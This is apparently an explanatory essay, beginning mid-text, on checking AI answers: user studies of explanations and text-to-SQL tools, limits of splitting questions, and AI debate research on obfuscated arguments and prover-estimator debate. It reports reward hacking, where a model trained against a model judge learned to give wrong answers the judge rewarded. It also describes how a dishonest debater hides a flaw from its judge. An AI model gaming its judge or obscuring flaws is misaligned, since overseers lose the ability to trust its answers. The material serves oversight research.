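These estimates are approximate, because the share of wrong answers averaged 30% and may have varied slightly between groups. Overall accuracy barely moved because people with explanations missed most of the errors but almost never rejected a correct answer, and there were more than twice as many correct answers as wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%.

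If the foundation filled in its table of grants this way, the last row would matter most. About 9% of the cells accepted by staff working from passages would be wrong, compared with about 21% for staff working from explanations. Staff working from passages would also send back more correct cells to be rechecked, which takes extra time but does no lasting harm.

### What the model was asked to explain

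The instructions to the model probably explain much of this result. The researchers gave it the article and the answer and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Sometimes the model instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so participants had good reason to read a one-sided defence as an independent judgment.

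So the experiment is strong evidence against giving users a justification as a check, but weaker evidence about a model that looks for errors or gives the case for and against an answer. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations that gave both sides reduced over-reliance (accepting an AI's output when it is wrong) but did not eliminate it.

Participants who saw the explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the passages or the full article, but they had more trust in the AI that had written the answers. People who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57). Trust may have led them to accept the answers, or they may have accepted the answers first and then concluded that the AI was reliable. Either way, asking users whether they trusted the explanations would not have revealed the problem.

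Irons and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to which part of the work the software did. The passages saved people from searching the article but left the decision to them. The explanations also gave them a decision, and people who are given one tend to engage less with the evidence.

### Simple answers and answers that combine several facts

The kind of support made no detectable difference to accuracy on short answers, such as where a study took place. On lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the recommended actions, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.08 after correction for multiple comparisons).

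The two shorter kinds of support led to opposite mistakes on these answers. People with explanations accepted too many, perhaps because checking a summary is hard work and they could rely on the explanation instead. People with passages accepted fewer than those with the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people with passages may have rejected answers that three paragraphs were not enough to confirm. The researchers decided to compare simple and combined answers only after seeing the main results, so the pattern needs another test.

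The foundation could still act on it with little effort. A passage is probably enough to check a grant's amount, but staff should be able to open the whole report when they check a summary of why a building project ran late.

The participants were paid volunteers reading about unfamiliar animals, and a professional who knows the documents might be better at resisting a bad explanation. But the researchers excluded articles for which participants had opened the support for too few of the answers or none, so the detection rates only describe people who looked at the support. Suppose users open the evidence for one answer in ten, as in the citation experiment, and catch 81% of the wrong answers they examine, as people with passages did. They would catch only about 8% of all the wrong answers, or more if they could tell which answers to doubt.

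### People who know SQL

Ipeirotis and Zheng tested whether people who know SQL get better answers when a model writes the query. Twenty analysts and graduate students each answered the same 12 questions about three databases. Half used a commercial product based on GPT-4o, which showed its query in an editable box. The other half wrote their own queries in an ordinary SQL editor.

| | Generated SQL | Hand-written SQL |
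|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 418 s | 629 s |
| Correct answers | 46% | 64% |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The group with generated SQL was about 31% faster on the measure that Ipeirotis and Zheng prefer, which gives less weight to a few very slow answers. It was also less accurate, but with ten people in each group the difference could be chance (p = 0.08). The 95% confidence interval runs from 39 percentage points worse to two points better. In one session the product timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that session, accuracy was 50% with generated SQL and 64% in the other group. There is therefore no evidence from this study that generated SQL made people more accurate, and it may have made them much less accurate.

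The first version of the paper, from November 2025, reported the opposite result for accuracy. Ipeirotis and Zheng later found they could not trace those figures to graded answers, so they regraded every query and published the data. The questions came from BIRD, whose reference queries are often wrong, so they also audited the 12 reference queries they used and corrected one.

One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people who were given generated SQL submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Abigail, Ansel and Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. The mistake can't be seen from the total alone, but a list of the 39 names would have exposed it in seconds, even to someone who couldn't read the query.

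Eleven participants talked through their work in recordings clear enough to analyse. Those writing SQL by hand explored the tables first, while those with the product generally left that to the model and checked its query afterwards. On hard questions, though, product users looked up tables and columns about as often as the others. Ipeirotis and Zheng conclude that the product moved work from writing queries to checking them.

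Whether the checking caught anything is unclear. The researchers had no record of the queries as the model first wrote them, so the participants may have repaired many errors or none. They did compare what people said during a task with whether the answer was correct:

| Remarks during the task | Correct with generated SQL | Correct with hand-written SQL |
|---|---|---|
| At least one positive remark | 57% | 65% |
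| No positive remark | 38% | 67% |
| Some expression of confusion | 31% | 57% |
| No expression of confusion | 67% | 88% |

The difference positive remarks made was well within chance for both groups, so a colleague's "looks good" is poor evidence that a query is right. Confusion looks more informative, but these figures include only four people with generated SQL. An organisation could still use it as an easy-to-collect signal by asking staff to pass on any query that puzzled them.

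The study's conditions may have affected the two groups differently. Every question had a hint naming the relevant columns, which removed much of the ambiguity that makes real questions hard. The fee was also fixed, so wrong answers did not reduce it. Ipeirotis and Zheng note that accepting a finished query is easier than abandoning a half-written one.

### Two tests of explained queries

People who don't know SQL need another way to inspect a query. Two studies of tools for this purpose seem to disagree, although three researchers worked on both.

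Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, asked 26 people at a university to repair queries that text-to-SQL models had got wrong. Nine had little or no experience of SQL. For each query, they could edit the SQL directly, with or without one of three tools. The first, DIY, split the query into steps, explained each one in plain language and provided drop-down menus for replacing columns and values. The second drew the query as a diagram. With the third, MISP, users answered questions in a chat.

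None of the tools made a detectable difference. Participants repaired 55% of the queries when editing the SQL alone, 56% with the steps, 60% with the diagram and 53% with the chat. Average times ranged from 110 to 129 seconds. On easy queries, direct editing was the fastest method, taking 32 seconds, compared with 96 for the chat.

Participants still liked the explanations, and half ranked the steps as the most useful method. Novices used the steps for 86% of the queries where they were available, and experts for 53%. Most participants said the steps helped them find the error, but half said the steps didn't help them repair it. Users could replace one column with another from the menu, but they had to edit the SQL to add a missing condition or remove an unwanted one.

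*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that removes this limit. The tool also explains a query step by step, and users can rewrite, add or delete a step in ordinary language. A model then changes the matching part of the SQL. Users can click on a step to see the rows it produces, and point at a column's name to highlight the column in the database.

Thirty people at a university, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid, DIY and MISP. They had ten minutes with each tool to answer eight questions. Of the questions they completed, they got 85% right with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP. SQLucid's lead was larger across all eight questions, including those people skipped or didn't reach. On average, they answered about 5.6 of the eight correctly with SQLucid, 3.5 with DIY and 1.6 with MISP.

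The studies asked different things of their participants:

| | Ning and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First query from the model | Always wrong | Right about half the time |
| Tools compared with | Editing the SQL directly | DIY and MISP |
| Ways to repair a query | Menus, chat or editing the SQL | Rewriting the steps, with SQLucid |
| Accuracy measured on | Queries that participants changed | Questions that participants completed |

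The second row resolves most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Ning and colleagues found that DIY and MISP were no better than editing SQL, and Tian and colleagues found that SQLucid was better than DIY and MISP. SQLucid may well be better than direct editing for people who can't write SQL, but Tian and colleagues didn't compare the two.

The first and last rows affect what the figures show about catching errors. Ning and colleagues discarded queries that participants had left unchanged, which made up less than 10% of the data. These would have included any wrong query that a participant read and thought was right, so the study is mainly about repair. They also counted a query as edited directly if the participant ignored the tool on offer, which blurs the comparison between tools. Participants in the other study had to decide whether a query needed repair. With MISP, 44%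 of the answers they considered finished were wrong.

A second, much smaller experiment had eight people use SQLucid with and without the highlighting and intermediate rows. Accuracy on completed questions was 81.6% with the text of the steps alone and 84.3% with all the features, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. But they completed 6.4 questions on average with all the features and 4.9 with the text alone. The highlighting and intermediate rows seem to have mainly saved time, while the steps themselves did most to prevent wrong answers.

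Both studies used models that are now old. SQLucid's model wrote a correct first query for only about half of the questions, and current models would do much better on the same questions. Neither result shows how carefully people read an explanation after 19 correct queries in a row. SQLucid's developers also ran its evaluation, and all the participants were students.

Longer records may benefit from the same treatment. MUSE, a system by Chen and colleagues, reorganises a data analysis agent's log into stages that users can read in summary or in detail, and it flags suspicious steps. In a test, 15 people finished in 17 minutes on average, 35% and 9% faster than with the two alternatives, and felt more confident about the results. Positive remarks revealed little about the accuracy of SQL queries, so this confidence needs to be checked separately against the number of errors people caught.

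### The two routes for someone without SQL

Suppose someone on the foundation's staff who has never used SQL asks about the 2024 school grants. If the answer cites passages, they can start checking immediately, because they already know how to read a grant report. But they can't tell from the passages that five grants are missing. In an earlier study that Irons and colleagues cite, people who worked from retrieved passages were faster than people with the full text, but missed more of the relevant information.

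A query covers every row of the table, but the staff member can't read it. An explanation like SQLucid's might describe the faulty query from the grant example in three steps:

1. Take the table of grants.
2. Keep the grants whose recipient type is "school" and whose report year is 2024.
3. Count them and average their amounts.

Anyone who knows that the foundation dates its grants by award year can object to the second step. The table compares what this person could find by each route, assuming that the system also displays the rows behind the query's result:

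| Error | With cited passages | With an explained query and its rows |
|---|---|---|
| Five school grants are missing | Nothing in the passages reveals it | A familiar school is not in the list |
| The system used the report year | A cited report may mention both years | The second step names the report year |
| A join counts three grants twice | Does not arise | Three schools appear twice in the list |
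| The system took the cost of a building for the grant | The cited report gives both figures | Only by following the row back to its report |

The staff member can more easily notice missing grants or the wrong year from the explained query, and a building's cost mistaken for the grant amount from the passages. Only a query can count grants twice through a join, but the list of rows reveals the duplicates. If a model filled in the table from documents, the staff member needs the rows to see which grants the system counted and the passages to check what the model entered for them.

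How the system produces the explanation also matters. SQLucid uses fixed grammar rules to translate each clause of the SQL, so the steps describe the query the database runs. If the query filters on the report year, the explanation will mention it. A language model given both the question and that query might instead write "grants from 2024", because that is what the user asked for. Asking the model to justify the query would make this problem worse if people react as they did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

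An accurate explanation can still mislead a reader who doesn't know the data. In *SQLucid*, the first author tried the tool on 100 questions and got 89 right. Five of the failures came from misunderstandings, such as searching for people whose citizenship is "French" in a table that stores "France". That step sounds correct in ordinary language, so a reader can find the error only by looking at the stored values or the rows that the step returns.

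In the main SQLucid experiment, people who had never used SQL answered 5.4 of the eight questions correctly on average, and experts answered 5.9. That is encouraging, but there were only five experts, and all the questions came with a clear description of what to find. Ipeirotis and Zheng say their own results don't extend to people who can't read SQL, and they recommend that organisations start with staff who can.

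None of these experiments gave the same questions to people using passages and people using queries, so their scores can't show whether passages or queries are easier to check. Irons and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong statements about an article, while the SQL studies measured how often people ended up with a correct query.

The foundation could run a small comparison itself, using 20 questions whose answers it has already established by hand. It would prepare a cited answer and an explained query for each question, plant errors in six of them, and give each version to half the staff. It would then record which answers staff accepted and how long they took. The planted errors should include both missing grants and wrong cells, because a test with only wrong cells would favour the passages and one with only missing grants would favour the query.

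## Where splitting into checkable steps stops working

Some questions have no known right answer to compare with, unlike a test in which an experimenter replaces a correct amount in a table with a wrong one. Splitting these questions doesn't help, because the smaller questions are no easier to settle. Other questions break into checkable steps, but there are so many steps, or each takes so much background reading, that an auditor would do better to answer the question from scratch.

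### Words without an agreed test

Suppose a trustee asks, "Which grant did the most good?" The foundation's table has no column for good, and adding one wouldn't help, because staff would still have to decide what to enter. A system could split the question into smaller ones about how many pupils each grant reached, how much they gained and what the grant cost. In this invented example, three schools have measured the extra progress their pupils made, in months of schooling:

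| School | Grant | Pupils reached | Extra months per pupil | Total months | Months per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby Primary | $10,000 | 50 | 6 | 300 | 30 |
| Corran High | $20,000 | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 10 |
| Dale Road School | $30,000 | 200 | 2 | 400 | 13.3 |

Corran High reached the most pupils, Dale Road produced the most total progress, and Ashby produced the most progress per dollar. An accountant could confirm every figure and still not know which school to name, because the answer depends on which measure the trustee cares about. Two careful people can disagree about that without either making a mistake. Even adding up progress involves a choice, because it treats six months for one pupil as equal to half a month for each of 12 pupils.

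Barnes and Christiano met a milder form of this problem in the experiments reported in *Debate update* (2020). Two people defended different answers to a physics question, and a judge who knew less physics decided between them. Sometimes the debaters weren't sure what the question meant, so Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", who ruled on its meaning without seeing the debate.

They also found that a dishonest debater could make a vague statement early on and later choose its most convenient meaning. Their remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the model when it makes the statement. The opponent can then ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which meaning later became convenient.

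The trustee can define the question herself. If she picks a measure before she learns which school it favours, the rest is arithmetic that a program can repeat. She can also ask for the winner under each measure, which takes almost no extra work and shows how much the result depends on the choice. The narrower question may still leave out something that matters to her, such as whether a grant kept a school open.

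### Judgements that experts can't spell out

A programme officer who has visited schools for 20 years may be able to tell from an application whether a building project will run late. When colleagues ask how, she mentions vague budgets and overconfident cover letters. A colleague who turns those remarks into a checklist can easily verify each item, but predicts delays much less accurately than she does.

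Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts use concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust them because of long experience, without being able to derive them from anything simpler. In an example from the discussion of *Debate update*, someone who has worked through many physics problems feels that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean.

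An honest expert may then have to construct an argument that differs from how they reached the answer, so it is hard to use such a difference as a sign of dishonesty.

The best reply is to check the expert's record. Suppose the officer wrote down predictions for 50 past projects and got 45 right. The 95% confidence interval for her accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. That is impressive if half the projects ran late, but less so if 40 did, because a colleague who always said "late" would have got 40 right. We can test a model's unexplained judgements the same way. The record supports trusting the next prediction if the project resembles the earlier ones, though it can't show whether that prediction is right.

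### Parts that make sense only together

A grant report says on page 3 that building work finished on schedule and on page 9 that the school revised the schedule twice. If one person checks page 3 against the completion certificate and another checks page 9 against the minutes, both will approve their page. Someone who read both pages would object to the summary "the project was never delayed".

Giving each checker more of the document prevents this mistake but uses up the savings from dividing the work. If n people each read a share c of a document with L pages, then:

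total reading = n × c × L

Ten people who each need a tenth of a 40-page report read 40 pages in total. If each needs 80% of it, they read 320 pages.

Ought studied how far people can divide up reasoning when each of them has little context. In one form of this, factored evaluation, each person judges one step of an argument without seeing the rest. This can fail when the meaning of a step depends on the parts the person can't see. For example, if a film review calls the ending "a triumph", someone who sees only that phrase will accept that the reviewer liked the ending, even if the rest of the review makes it obvious that the phrase is sarcastic.

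Ought also tried a relay in which each person worked on a programming puzzle for a few minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and handed over to the next person. According to a participant's later account, people spent most of their time catching up and often repeated each other's work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone.

In a public Q&A in August 2022, Ought explained why it had learned less from its early experiments than it hoped. It had to choose which tasks people would divide up, such as reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether they had picked an unsuitable task or whether the method didn't work. The findings seemed heavily dependent on the task and unlikely to carry over to real use.

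Some AI safety researchers think the relay's failure was predictable, because companies constantly try to divide intellectual work and usually do it badly. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows contract law, but together they tend to write a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer. Similarly, the best fix for a laser problem may be a software change that only someone who understands both would think of. The researchers add that a method that keeps splitting questions into smaller ones can fail because of a single part that nobody can divide.

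Defenders of the approach reply that a few minutes may be too short, and at least one researcher predicted before the relay that explaining a hard puzzle would take longer than solving it. They add that people in a company have different aims and training, whereas copies of one model are identical, and developers can work out a procedure once and give it to all of them. They also cite production lines and competitive markets as evidence that some work divides well. Critics accept that some work divides well but doubt that this is true of most problems. They also think that shared aims solve only part of the difficulty, because well-meaning colleagues still don't know what the others know.

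The criticism is strongest against the claim that any question can be split, but an auditor doesn't need every question to be splittable. Ought successfully split the question of whether a trial used a placebo, and the failure of a puzzle relay doesn't change that result. For questions that need more context, the best reply is to give each checker the whole document and one narrow question. Models can do this cheaply. However, the extra context can bring back the bias that factored decomposition reduced by withholding the original question.

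### When checking takes longer than starting again

Splitting an answer into n parts saves work only if:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + c(together) < c(afresh)

Each c on the left is the effort needed to check one part, and c(together) is the effort needed to check that the parts together settle the question. The right side is the effort needed to answer the question without the system.

The count and average of the school grants satisfy the inequality easily. To verify them from a table that a model filled in, staff have to check 58 cells. If each takes 33 seconds, the average for people who judged answers from passages, that comes to about 32 minutes. Allow ten more minutes to read the query and confirm that every report has a row. Reading all 40 reports at six minutes each would take four hours:

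32 + 10 = 42 minutes < 240 minutes

People who work from passages miss some errors, so the foundation might have a second person check every cell. The total would still be only 74 minutes, and the cells would not need checking again even if staff later used the table for 50 other questions.

Now suppose a trustee asks why Dale Road's building project ran late, and the system answers with a chain of eight steps, each with a citation. Finding and reading each passage takes three minutes. To judge whether those eight steps explain the delay, and whether something more important is missing, the trustee has to read the school's report, which takes 20 minutes. She could have read it and written her own answer in 25:

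8 × 3 + 20 = 44 minutes > 25 minutes

If she left out the last check, whether the eight steps are enough, checking the steps would take 24 minutes and seem to save her a minute. The last check is easy to leave out because the system displays the steps but not that question.

Developers can also split questions out of habit. Ought said it sometimes worried about using decomposition where it wasn't needed, though it saw learning where the method was useful as part of its research.

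### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Some arguments have too many steps for an auditor to check them all, even though any single step can be checked. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion holds only if every step is sound, and exactly one is unsound. An auditor who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the unsound one, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance.

Random checks work much better on an argument that can survive a few mistakes. If a 1,000-step argument had 50 bad steps, the fewest that would make its conclusion fail, 20 random checks would find at least one of them about 64% of the time. Sixty checks would find one about 95% of the time.

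Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can construct the fragile kind of argument on purpose, without knowing where the flaw is. They call this an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a statement that would help the case and that is about as likely to be true as false if the conclusion is wrong. The debater then argues that the statement is true and that it implies the conclusion.

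Their version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be a false conclusion and A a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because its condition isn't met. So exactly one claim is false, but nobody can tell which one without working out whether A is true. The debater can defend each claim with two more of the same kind, and exactly one of the four will be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

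Another example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is wrong but would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater can explain that factoring is known to be hard. In the arguments they constructed for their physics questions, the honest debater had no known hard problem to point to.

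A judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody has located an error, because sound arguments can look the same. A dishonest debater can say that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out some honest arguments in full, they reached around 30 claims in each before the halfway point. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim.

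These findings came from people debating a small set of physics problems. In 2025, Barnes wrote that the honest debaters might have done better with arguments that relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought it plausible that the method for constructing obfuscated arguments doesn't work for every statement.

A thousand steps are no longer a serious obstacle if a model can check each one. If it catches the bad step and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a person has about 11 steps to examine. Barnes and Christiano make the same point about their own method. With enough computing power to check every step, they say, the debaters could write out their full arguments and wouldn't need a complicated debate. The obfuscated arguments problem remains when the full argument is too long even for machines to check.

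### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which nobody has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimated probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

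In each round, the prover scores points if it correctly predicts the direction in which the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent. For example, the estimator is inconsistent if it gives a claim a probability of 10% when its probabilities for the subclaims imply 60%. In the last round, the score depends on how the estimator's probability compares with the person's verdict. The estimator loses the points the prover gains.

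Take the argument with 1,024 steps and one hidden flaw, and let the prover split it in half each time. The estimator has good reason to believe that the conclusion is false but doesn't know where the flaw is. For a block of m steps it can answer:

probability that the block is sound = 1 − m ÷ 1,024

This gives a probability of being sound of 0% for the whole argument, 50% for each half, 75% for each quarter and about 99.9% for a single step. These figures are consistent, because a half is sound only if neither of its quarters contains the flaw, and 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. Suppose the prover says at the end that the probability for its chosen step was too low. If the step is sound, the prover gains 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. If it is the flawed step, which happens in one case in 1,024, the prover loses 0.999. On average the prover gains nothing, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

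The method disadvantages honest provers. If all 1,024 steps are sound but the estimator gives the same probabilities, the honest prover gains only 0.001, and the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart by their scores.

An argument based on several independent studies does much better. Suppose eight of 12 studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that a majority do. The claim is false only if at least two of the eight are wrong, so to reject it, the estimator must assign the eight studies error probabilities that add up to at least 2. At least one study must then have an error probability of 25% or more. The prover picks that study. If a person confirms that it is sound, the prover gains at least 0.25, 250 times as much as with the long chain.

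Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong:

Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

For the eight studies, ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. For a conclusion that needs all 1,024 steps, ρ is 1,024 when the steps are taken together. At the same error rate, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

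### What the guarantee assumes

The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover with a ρ-stable argument has an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the average score across all questions below:

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest prover is guaranteed at least 1/256, so the margin η must be well below 1/256 to separate honest provers from dishonest ones. The estimator can reduce η by computing more, but the bound on its computation grows as 1/η², so halving η quadruples the bound. The bound also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

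The guarantee for honest provers also requires the prover to have the correct answer to every subclaim in its argument. If it doesn't, or if the argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true conclusion. The limit on dishonest provers requires neither condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a true conclusion the safe way to fail. That is reasonable when a wrong answer could do serious harm, but users would lose every correct answer that has no stable argument.

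*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the first version more plainly. In the discussion there, Irving adds that the estimator must have access to the same knowledge as the prover, for instance because both are copies of one model. A much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. He also accepts that systematic errors by the human judges can undermine the method before the debate begins.

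Barnes found the technical work impressive but wrote that it doesn't solve the examples for which she and Christiano had described the problem. She noted that the definition of stability excluded any proof in which every step has to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since found an error in that definition and replaced it in a version dated July 2026. The new definition doesn't strictly exclude such proofs, but as the chain of 1,024 steps shows, the score it guarantees is so small that telling a sound proof from a flawed one would take at least as much work as checking the steps.

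Debate may therefore be most useful where evidence accumulates from many sources, as in reviews of medical studies. Before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence. They leave open whether judges can tell that evidence is independent. Eight studies based on the same faulty data, for example, would look like eight separate pieces of evidence but should count as one.

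### Training models to debate this way

The theorem describes what the best strategies achieve, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. Each debate started with the claim that a particular multiple-choice answer was correct. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge.

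Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average score remained near or below zero. In a sample debate with a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level. An eight-billion-parameter version did no better after four days of training.

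Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the theory, but they attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between its incentives and the way models learn. The experiment can't establish that this mismatch was the cause. Models that write incoherent subclaims would fail under almost any scoring rule, and much stronger models were available in 2026. The training also differed from the theory, because the estimator learned to match the judges' verdicts rather than to minimise the prover's score. The debates were short, and none of the tests used arguments with a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol handles obfuscation.

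### Impossible or merely expensive

More computing power can produce the ranking under a hundred measures, but a person still has to pick the one that matches what the trustee means by "good". The problem of context is mostly one of expense. A model can read all 40 reports for each of the 58 cells, and this will become cheaper. A person's time doesn't fall in price the same way, so the inequality can still fail for any check that only a person can make.

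The programme officer's judgement is harder to classify. Nobody has proved that her reasons can't be written out, but the written version may be far too long to be useful. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same possibility for AI systems, where a computation that is short in the model's own terms can become infeasibly long in a form that people can judge.

In the 2018 theory of debate, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find a flaw hidden in a long argument. Barnes and Christiano argue that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough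 to write out and check.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) gives protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. This takes a lot of work for a long argument and is infeasible for an astronomically long one. Faster computers make longer arguments feasible, but some arguments will always be too long. For RSA-2048 the obstacle could even disappear, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a fast factoring method would let the honest debater identify the false claim immediately.

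### What to do when the steps can't be checked

When nobody can explain a judgement, the best fallback is to test the whole system on questions with known answers, which doesn't require inspecting its steps. If the foundation asks it 200 such questions and it gets 190 right, its accuracy on similar questions is probably between 91% and 97%. However, questions with known answers are usually easier, such as the amount of a grant. The outcomes of long-term decisions are often unavailable, as Ought argued. A good score on grant amounts is weak evidence that the system can judge which grant will do the most good over 20 years.

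Barnes prefers experiments that test whether a method gets the right answer very reliably over those that test whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant amount. A method that raises accuracy from 60% to 65% can pass the second kind of test and still be useless to an auditor.

Using models as checkers makes it practical to check more steps, but training a system against a checker can make the checker less reliable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports experiments with mathematics problems in which a model acted as judge and supplied the rewards. When a single model was trained this way, its reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell, because it had learned to give answers the judge rewarded even when they were wrong. Training two models to debate in front of the judge could reduce this problem. The researchers could detect the fall in accuracy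 only because they had the correct answers, which an auditor of an open-ended question would lack.

The checker also has to be capable enough. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer without an opponent. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate helped a weaker model judge a stronger one, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. An organisation that uses a cheap model to check an expensive one should therefore test that pair on its own questions, including some with answers it knows are wrong.

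Narrowing the question works well when the original has a vague term, as long as the answer states the narrower question. Staff can check the claim "Ashby Primary's grant produced the most progress per dollar". If the system shortens it to "Ashby Primary's grant did the most good", staff can no longer check it. Narrowing is less useful for the delayed building project, because a list of dates won't explain why the work was late.

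Declining to answer is the safest choice when a mistake would do serious harm and the conclusion depends on a long chain of steps that nobody can check in full. But someone may still have to decide, and a bare refusal gives them no information to help them. For the trustee, the system could return the table of pupils, progress and costs, name the school that comes first on each measure, and leave the choice between the measures to her.
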